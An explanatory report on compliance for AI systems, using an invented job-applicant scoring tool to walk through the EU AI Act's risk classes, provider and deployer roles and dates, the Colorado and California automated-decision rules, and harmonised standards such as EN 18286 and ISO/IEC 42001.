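# Compliance for AI systems: standards, testing before release, accountability and explanation

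## What compliance means for an AI system

Compliance for an AI system means showing, with evidence others can check, that the system meets the rules that apply to it. The rules may come from a statute, a regulator's guidance, a contract or a public commitment. Makers of lifts, medicines and toys have worked this way for decades. They find out which rules apply to them, test the product, keep records and let someone else inspect the records.

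This routine does not fit AI systems well. The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive law on the subject so far, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (Article 3, as reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text). Most current systems make these inferences using patterns learnt from data, so nobody can find out how often a system goes wrong, or whether it treats men and women alike, just by reading the program. Somebody has to run it and count the results. A system can also comply with every rule and still be unsafe or unfair, while a harmless one can be out of compliance because its maker kept no records.

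### A tool that scores job applicants

The example throughout is an invented company that sells recruiters a tool for scoring job applications. The tool estimates how well each application matches the job on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better matches. Employers in Germany, Colorado and New York City use it and invite applicants who score 70 or more to an interview.

The cut-off of 70 is the threshold. An employer has to set one before a score can determine whether an applicant is invited or rejected. The employer can read a score of 70 as a 70% chance of doing the job well only if someone has checked that about 70% of applicants with that score do it well.

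The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here the invitation. If 60 people over fifty apply and 15 of them score at least 70, the selection rate for that group is 15/60, or 25%. If the employer then raises the threshold to 80 and only 6 of the 60 reach it, the rate falls to 10%, even though the software is unchanged.

This is one reason the law has to specify who is responsible for what. Under the AI Act, a provider is an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the company is the provider and the employers are deployers. The same organisation can hold both roles, as an employer would if it built a scoring tool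 and used it under its own name. The provider knows the training data and the test results, while the deployer knows who applies and can change the threshold, so neither can show on its own that the whole arrangement meets the rules.

### From legal requirement to consequence

A chain of six links connects a statute to a score on a recruiter's screen: a legal requirement, a technical criterion, a test, recorded evidence, a checker and a consequence.

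For example, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (those that face the strictest duties short of a ban because of their use or their place in a regulated product) to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The requirement contains no number, so the company must turn it into a technical criterion that a measurement can meet or miss. One such criterion is that the shares of men and women who score at least 70 may differ by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The test is to run the tool on a large set of applications and count who reaches 70. The evidence is a record of the applications, the version of the tool, the result and the date. A checker, who may be a colleague from outside the development team, an outside auditor or a public authority, then reads the record and may repeat the test. The consequence is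 that the company may sell the tool, or has to repair it, withdraw it or pay a fine.

Compliance can fail at any of these links while the others hold. The company may overlook a requirement, such as a city rule in a market it entered late. A criterion can also fail to achieve its purpose. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A developer can obey the ban to the letter, and the model may still learn to discriminate through postal codes that correlate with race.

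Tests also go wrong, often because of their data. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm that favoured men. Coglianese and Crum trace this bias to training data in which male applicants heavily outnumbered women. A test that used the same records and treated the old hiring decisions as correct might well have rated the algorithm as accurate.

The remaining failures are more mundane. A record may omit which version passed. The checker may lack the skill or access to find anything, or may not exist yet. When enforcement of the AI Act began, the European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities. A fine may also cost less than the repair. Errors early in the chain are hard to notice later, because the record of a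 well-run test won't show a checker that the test used the wrong criterion.

### Kinds of rule

The kind of rule determines how much of this chain the law itself specifies. A design rule prescribes how to build a product or what may go into it. A performance rule sets a result and leaves the method to the maker. A management rule prescribes a process in which the organisation must look for risks, deal with them, record what it did and keep looking.

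AI law contains all three but leans on management rules, and Coglianese and Crum defend that lean. Their example of a design rule is Article 10 of the AI Act, which regulates the statistical properties of the data that providers use to train certain systems. The trouble with such rules, in their view, is that the regulator must know in advance which designs are safe, and developers usually know more about that than regulators do. (Article 10 is in fact softer than the example suggests. It calls for "appropriate" statistical properties and leaves the provider to work out what those are.)

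Car brakes are an example of a product that a performance rule can cover. A braking system that uses AI can take the same test as any other braking system, because the task is narrow and everyone agrees on what counts as stopping in time. No comparable test exists for a large language model, which people use for coding, research, drafting and much else. Its potentially harmful outputs are too many and too hard to define for an outside regulator to list.

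Article 9 of the Act is a management rule that requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management over the system's whole life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, evaluates them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, watches for new ones after sale, and takes measures against them. The regulator needs to know whether the provider looked for risks, but not what those risks are.

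Coglianese and Crum cite studies from other fields finding that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan for prevention, and that foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They add that good results are never guaranteed. The comparison with AI is weaker than it first appears, because pollution and food poisoning can be measured to see whether the plans worked, but for many uses of AI nobody has agreed on what to measure. Coglianese and Crum also suggest that an outside review of the developer's plans might have led to more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which is plausible but is a conjecture about one accident.

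The hiring tool is more like the brakes than like the language model, because its task is narrow and anyone with the data can compute selection rates. The obstacle to a performance rule is a non-technical disagreement about how large a difference between groups the law should tolerate.

Rules also differ in when they apply. Some demand checks before release. The AI Act's main check of this kind is the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Liability applies after somebody suffers harm and brings a claim, and a court decides who pays. Checks before release can stop a bad product before it hurts anyone, but the tester has to guess how people will use it. Liability deals with harm that has happened, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to guard against dangers that no regulator thought of. However, it depends on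 somebody noticing the harm. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and would need to know how hundreds of other people fared before suspecting that the tool had treated a whole group badly. Each approach therefore makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, and a company's test records from before release may be used as evidence in court years later.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

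The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the rules for these models as based on their capabilities.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next level is high risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU product law already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system,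 so the invented company's tool belongs at this level.

Systems in the next class down carry only transparency duties. A chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Everything else counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no specific requirements for it. The classes can overlap. If the hiring tool interviewed applicants by chat, its provider would have the chatbot duty as well as the high-risk ones.

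The duties start at different times, and the European Union changed several dates in the summer of 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start by sixteen months for listed high-risk uses and by a year for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. With those changes, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is as follows.

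| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these, the prohibitions, AI literacy and the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 to mark their output |
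| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Enforcement since August 2026 therefore covers only part of the Act. A company that breaches the transparency duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, systems that a model's own provider builds on that model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the hiring tool.

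In December 2026, the high-risk duties are still a year away for the German employer and its supplier. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws already bind them, as they did before the AI Act.

There is also an exception for older systems. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the European Union's amending regulation, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exception also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 and then left unchanged could stay outside the high-risk regime indefinitely, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case its provider and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A company that keeps developing its product cannot rely on the exception for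 long.

### The United States

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. A company that sells AI systems to employers in Denver and New York City faces a state statute, a city rule on automated hiring tools, and federal discrimination law decades older than the technology. There is also guidance from sector regulators, such as those for banking and medical devices, and there are voluntary undertakings such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026.

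State AI laws are still changing. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new statute drops many of the old one's process duties, including impact assessments, so not every law leans towards management rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) summarises the remaining duties as transparency, documentation and consumer rights where an automated tool materially influences an important decision about a person. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by a Republican and a Democratic member of the House that would override state AI laws for three years. Colorado's statute and California's new regulations on automated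 decisions both start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The employer in Colorado will therefore have duties specific to automated decisions eleven months before the high-risk rules apply to the employer in Germany.

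## Finding out which rules apply

Whether these dates matter to a company depends on what its system is for, what its role is and where the affected people are. Checking these in a fixed order helps, because an early "no" can make the remaining checks unnecessary.

### Classification under the AI Act

The first question is whether the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which depends on whether it infers how to produce its outputs. The Act's recitals exclude software that only applies rules people wrote, such as a spreadsheet that adds up points for each qualification using weights a recruiter typed in. The invented company's tool learnt its weights from data, so it is an AI system. The architecture makes no difference. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act never mentions agents (software that plans and carries out a series of steps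 with little human involvement), but that every agent meets the definition. An agent that ranked CVs and then booked the interviews would be classified in the same way as the scoring tool.

The next point is the intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. All of these count, so a company that advertises to recruiters would struggle to avoid the rules for hiring systems by writing "not for hiring decisions" in the manual.

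The Act bans some purposes outright. Scoring applications is not one of them, but reading applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews very probably is, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons.

If no ban applies, the company checks the two routes into the high-risk class. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, but only if the product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess the product. The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, whatever the product. Point 4(a) of Annex III lists recruitment uses, including analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the hiring tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

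The exemption is in Article 6(3). A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
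- detect where someone's decisions depart from their usual pattern, without replacing or swaying their judgement unless a person properly reviews the matter
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents

However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. Scoring how well someone matches a job is profiling, so the company cannot claim the exemption by calling its tool "preparatory", even if employers give the score little weight. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and show them to an authority on request.

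Recruitment tools are easy to classify under the EU AI Act. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five put a résumé-ranking tool in the high-risk class. They disagreed about the other system, which outlined organs in medical scans and predicted body statistics. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. None of the experts was a lawyer, but the providers who must make this judgement first often aren't either.

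The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) cites a draft with practical examples. A provider should check for a final version before relying on the draft, and even final guidelines would not bind a court.

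### Roles and places

Once a company knows its system is high-risk, it still has to work out whether it is the provider or a deployer, because the provider's duties are much heavier. Article 25 describes three ways a deployer, importer or distributor can become the provider of a high-risk system.

The first way is to rebrand the tool. If the German employer puts its own name on it, the employer takes on the provider's duties, although a contract can allocate them differently. The second is to modify the tool substantially, which roughly means making a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. Retraining the tool on the employer's own staff records could qualify, but raising the threshold from 70 to 80 would not if the provider had planned for employers to set it. The third is to give a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk,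 as when a personnel department starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It still has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a warning may therefore have to give the authorities a technical file without being able to get the information needed to complete it.

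The Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and to deployers located there. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. For example, it covers a Denver firm that uses AI to score applications for jobs at its Munich office, even if the software and the recruiters are in Colorado.

### Two American scope tests

The California and Colorado rules that start on 1 January 2027 apply based on how much an automated tool contributes to an important decision about a person. Neither state's rules have risk classes, and the two states set very different thresholds for that contribution.

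California's regulations cover a tool that processes personal information and "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the tool's output without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a person counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations also apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers. That law excludes a business if it has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

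Colorado's SB 26-189 has no size threshold and applies to non-profits too. It covers tools whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Both states cover hiring, lending, housing, education and healthcare, and Colorado adds insurance and essential government services.

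In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards for when a factor's influence is trivial, or de minimis. Under the first, only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor would be de minimis. Under the second, a factor could be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger part. If an employer gave the tool's score a weight of 20% and the recruiter's own assessment 80%, the score would be more than de minimis under the first standard but might well be de minimis under the second. The department chose the second for its October draft, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's comments (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

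Under both versions, if the decision-maker saw a score about a person and the decision agreed with it, the state would presume that the score had materially influenced the decision unless the employer proved otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because it also catches a careful recruiter who reaches the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption, and only the employer has records of how the recruiter decided. Without those records, a rejected applicant could hardly prove that the score had influenced the decision.

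Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November 2026 and kept the presumption. On Staney's reading, the presumption applies once a recruiter has seen the score. To rebut it, the employer would need evidence that the recruiter consulted other material, had enough time for a real review and was allowed to overrule the tool. The department has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that such a statement does not bind the department.

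Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). They challenged the 2024 statute, which Colorado has since replaced. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement that xAI would ask for an injunction only after the rulemaking, and that the attorney general would not enforce the Act against xAI until the court ruled on that request. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. The suspension Jenner & Block describe protects only xAI, so an employer in Denver should plan for 1 January.

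### The hiring tool under three laws

Suppose the invented company also wins a California customer with $40 million in annual revenue. In all three places, the employer invites everyone who scores at least 70 and rejects the rest without anyone reading the applications. The table shows how each law applies to this arrangement and what happens when one fact changes.

| Facts | EU AI Act | California | Colorado |
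|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone decides | High-risk | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter also reads every file | High-risk | Not covered, if the review meets the state's test | Presumed covered; the employer can rebut this |
| The tool only sorts files by date | Not an AI system | Not covered | Not covered |
| The employer builds the tool from a general-purpose model | High-risk; the employer is provider and deployer | Covered | Covered |

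The recruiter's role matters most in California. The employer falls outside the rules there if the recruiter weighs the score against the application and can overrule it, but not if the recruiter opens each file and then follows the score. In Colorado, the employer can use the same careful review as evidence to rebut the presumption. In the EU, the review does not change the tool's classification, because the tool is still meant to evaluate candidates and still profiles them.

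Sorting by date needs no inference, so a tool that does only this is not an AI system under the AI Act. If the tool used a language model to find the dates in scanned letters, it would be an AI system, but it could probably use the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Colorado has a similar exclusion for tools used solely to organise or route information for human review. An employer that receives 500 applications and reads only the first 100 could lose that exclusion, because the order of the files then determines who is considered. A list sorted by match is different even without such a cutoff. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded from the August draft that the presumption would apply if a recruiter looked at a ranked list and hired from the top.

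When an employer builds its own hiring tool on a general-purpose model, the main change is that it becomes the system's provider as well as its deployer. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act then regulates both the model and the system. The model's maker is responsible for the model, and the employer is responsible for the hiring system, with no supplier to produce the technical file.

In California and Colorado, the employer's duties follow from how it uses the tool, even if it built the tool itself. The model's maker may have no duties under the Colorado Act. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*, the Act excludes chatbots if nobody presents or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. The invented company could face an extra duty if it built its product on someone else's language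 model. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed that such a "midstream developer" collect the documentation for any covered component and pass it on to customers.

### Automated compliance checkers

Small companies often use free online tools to find out which rules apply to them. Tao and colleagues report that one such checker for the AI Act had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. They started from 45 checkers and studied 12, of which eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as model documentation.

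The researchers wrote six scenarios whose correct legal answers differ: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They entered each scenario into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports, and separately checked which articles of the Act each of the 12 tools covered.

Ten of the 12 covered the prohibited practices and the high-risk classification. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, such as data governance and human oversight. Only one of the eight questionnaires dealt with most of these articles, partly because a few questions can establish whether a system screens CVs but not whether its training data were adequate.

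Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that stated the user's role, and only two produced reports that stated whether the user had a system or a model. If the report doesn't state the role, an employer may receive a list of its supplier's duties or miss its own.

The advice was also vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is proper, because a checker does not have all the facts, but Tao and colleagues found that reports often did not identify which missing fact would resolve the uncertainty. In the average report, 84% of the sentences with words such as "must" and "should" fell outside what the researchers classed as an instruction. That figure drops to 33% if a bare statement of a legal duty counts as advice.

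Some tools gave wrong or inconsistent results. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot running on GPT-4o classified a system as prohibited, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, so a user who misunderstands a term can describe their system incorrectly and still get a definite result.

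Tao and colleagues did not determine the correct legal answer for every output, and they still give August 2026 as the date when most of the remaining duties begin. Their results therefore measure coverage and clarity better than legal accuracy. Tao and colleagues recommend the checkers for a first look. By filling in a questionnaire, the invented company can learn within minutes that recruitment is a listed use and that it should find out whether it is a provider. It should then check the answer against the current text of the Act and keep a record of the facts it entered, so that it can repeat the exercise when the tool or the law changes.

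## Using standards and building a quality management system

Once the invented company knows that its hiring tool is high-risk and that it is the provider, it has to work out what the AI Act requires in practice. Article 17 requires it to have a quality management system, which is the set of written policies, procedures and roles an organisation uses to keep its products compliant. The article lists thirteen things the system must include, such as test procedures and data management, but gives little detail on any of them. EU product law usually leaves such detail to technical standards.

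### From legal requirement to harmonised standard

Since 1985, EU legislators have written the essential requirements, and private standards organisations have written the technical part. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The European Commission described the process for producing one in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

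The Commission begins by sending a formal request. For the AI Act, it sent one to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and an amended version in June 2025. The committees accepted, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts join through national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials observe the work. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text.

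A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone may comment through a national body. The members of CEN and CENELEC then hold a formal vote. These members are the national bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The quality management standard, EN 18286, went to enquiry in October 2025, and voting closed on 11 June 2026.

The Commission then checks the standard against the law and its own request. Under its checklist, a standard should, among other things, leave no room for arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as it did for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

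Publication in the Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Using the standard is voluntary, and the duty in Article 17 is the same either way. If the hiring company follows EN 18286, an authority has to show what is wrong, whereas the company would have to convince the authority that procedures it wrote itself are good enough.

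### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

CEN's enquiry draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), equates quality with compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. A provider with a very accurate product but no plan for reporting serious incidents would therefore fall short. The draft's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The table follows the draft's arrangement, though some clause titles changed before publication, and gives examples of what the hiring company might produce under each clause.

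| Clause in the draft | Matters covered | Examples for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Applicable rules, scope, compliance strategy, control of documents | A list of the rules that apply, a plan for meeting them, a procedure for storing and dating records |
| 5. Management responsibility | Quality policy, roles and authority | A policy approved by management, a named person who can stop a release |
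| 6. Planning | Risks to the working of the management system, quality objectives | A plan for replacing the only employee who can run the bias tests |
| 7. Support | Resources, competence, communication | Training records, a procedure for answering authorities and customers |
| 8. Product realisation | Risks from the product, life cycle, design, verification and validation, data, environmental sustainability, product documentation | A risk file, test plans and results, a record of where the training applications came from |
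| 9. Operation and control | Deployment, suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, serious incidents, failures to meet requirements | A monitoring plan, a log of changes, a procedure for reporting incidents |
| 10. Performance evaluation | Review and improvement of the management system | Dated minutes of reviews, with the actions agreed |

The clauses are meant to work together. Suppose an employer complains that the tool gives low scores to applicants with foreign diplomas, and the company finds that the tool misreads those diplomas. Under clause 9, the company records the failure and takes corrective action. The draft defines corrective action as removing the cause and preventing a recurrence, so rescoring the affected applicants would not be enough. The company has to find out why the tool misread the diplomas, change the tool, test the new version under clause 8 and update the documentation.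 At the next review under clause 10, management should ask why the original tests missed the problem.

The draft also separates risks to the management system itself, such as the departure of a key employee (Clause 6), from risks the product creates for people's health, safety and fundamental rights (Clause 8). An annex describes how to consult those affected about their rights, but it is "informative", meaning it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

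A company that already has a quality system for another purpose can extend it. Makers of medical devices, for example, commonly follow ISO 13485, and the draft does not require them to keep a second system. The AI Act originally let only microenterprises meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 extended this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises.

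Annex ZA of EN 18286 lists the legal provisions the standard covers, and the presumption of conformity extends only to these. They are Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must include, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. This scope is narrower than CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says that the standard "changes everything".

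The presumption does not cover what the documentation must contain or the Act's substantive requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. If the hiring company follows EN 18286, an authority will presume that it has proper procedures for managing its training data, but not that the data represent older applicants adequately or that the tool scores them accurately.

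### The missing standards and the postponement

Other standards are meant to cover those subjects, but the European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act to have appeared. The rest, including those on risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity, were still under development. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a working draft when EN 18286 went to enquiry, even though EN 18286 refers readers to it for more on fundamental rights. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It instead points their providers to a Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

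CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards for high-risk systems. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The Commission had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, with about a dozen officials, and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work.

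By then the high-risk duties were less than a year away, due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies might have to design their own way of meeting each requirement, then redo the work when the standards arrived. The Digital Omnibus gives the late standards as a reason for postponing the duties, and says that keeping the old date could have increased costs significantly.

The duties could legally have started without standards, since standards are voluntary. The postponement saves providers some money but leaves job applicants without the protection of the high-risk rules for sixteen months. It was easier to justify for small companies, which can seldom afford to work out for themselves how to comply with every article, than for large ones with compliance departments.

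The new dates are fixed, so if the standard on bias is still missing on 2 December 2027, the hiring company will have to comply without it. As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

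### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Before EN 18286 existed, many companies had begun to organise their AI work using one of two other documents, both published in 2023. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system in any organisation that develops or uses AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a guide to handling AI risks. It divides the work into setting policies and responsibilities ("govern"), describing a system's context and possible harms ("map"), measuring those risks ("measure"), and deciding which to treat first and how ("manage").

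| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meeting the AI Act's duties for providers | Managing an organisation's AI activities | Helping organisations identify and reduce AI risks |
| Certification | Possible, but the presumption does not depend on it | Yes, by independent certification bodies | NIST offers none |
| Effect under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity for the provisions in Annex ZA | No presumption | No presumption |

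Other laws can give such documents legal weight. Colorado's 2024 statute, since replaced, would have offered a defence in some cases to companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A customer can also make either document binding by writing it into a contract.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the harmonised standard for Article 17. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a hiring tool that rejects good applicants over fifty may pose little risk to its maker if nobody is likely to notice, but the applicants still lose their chance of a job. A company can consider harm to applicants under ISO/IEC 42001, and a careful one will, but the Commission objected that the standard's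 aims differ from those of the Act.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is also weak evidence of how any one system performs, because the certifier audits the organisation. Suppose the hiring company's procedure is to measure selection rates every quarter and have a manager review the differences between groups. The auditor checks a sample of records and confirms that the company took the measurements and the manager signed them off. The company has followed its procedure even if the manager accepted a large gap between older and younger applicants every quarter. A competitor with a much smaller gap could hold the same certificate. The company may also release a new version of the tool a week after the audit.

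The certificate is still useful to an employer choosing a supplier, since a company that keeps orderly records is more likely to have test results to show. The employer should then ask for the results. The supplier can also reuse much of the paperwork for EN 18286, and an annex to the draft shows which of its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

### Objections to leaving the detail to standards bodies

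Harmonised standards used to cover matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them to attest compliance with fundamental rights, according to the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, cites their observation. Article 9 of the Act requires any risk remaining after a provider's precautions to be "acceptable". How much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool is a moral and political question, and the group objects to private bodies answering it when legislators or judges normally would.

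The Commission replies that it told CEN and CENELEC in its request to bring in expertise on fundamental rights, that trade unions and consumer and equality bodies take part, and that it reviews every standard before giving it legal effect. These safeguards are real but do not fully answer the objection. The Commission checks each standard against the Act, which sets no figure for acceptable bias. It also says that it may not interfere with technical content so long as a standard meets the legal requirements. If JTC 21 chose a lenient limit, the Commission would therefore have little basis in the text of the Act for rejecting the standard.

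#### Who sits on the committee

This makes the membership of JTC 21 important. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, largely on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the 143.

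In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that more than 200 experts were registered, so the group had found only some of them. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

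Neither figure is conclusive, because people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn or answer a questionnaire about diversity may not be typical of the members. The category of "independents" could also include consultants whose clients are unknown. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

Counting committee members is a crude way to measure influence, because a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries and then discovering that "they all have the same line manager". But an association of small businesses, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group that produced EN 18286 and is responsible for the risk management standard. This suggests that the largest companies do not control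 everything, although chairing a group does not give a small organisation the staff time it lacks. The EU helps fund the participation of such groups. The European consumer body ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, of which AI is only one part.

#### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, asking that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings. It also wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that requiring this declaration would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the necessary expertise. It also argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests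 of CEN and CENELEC.

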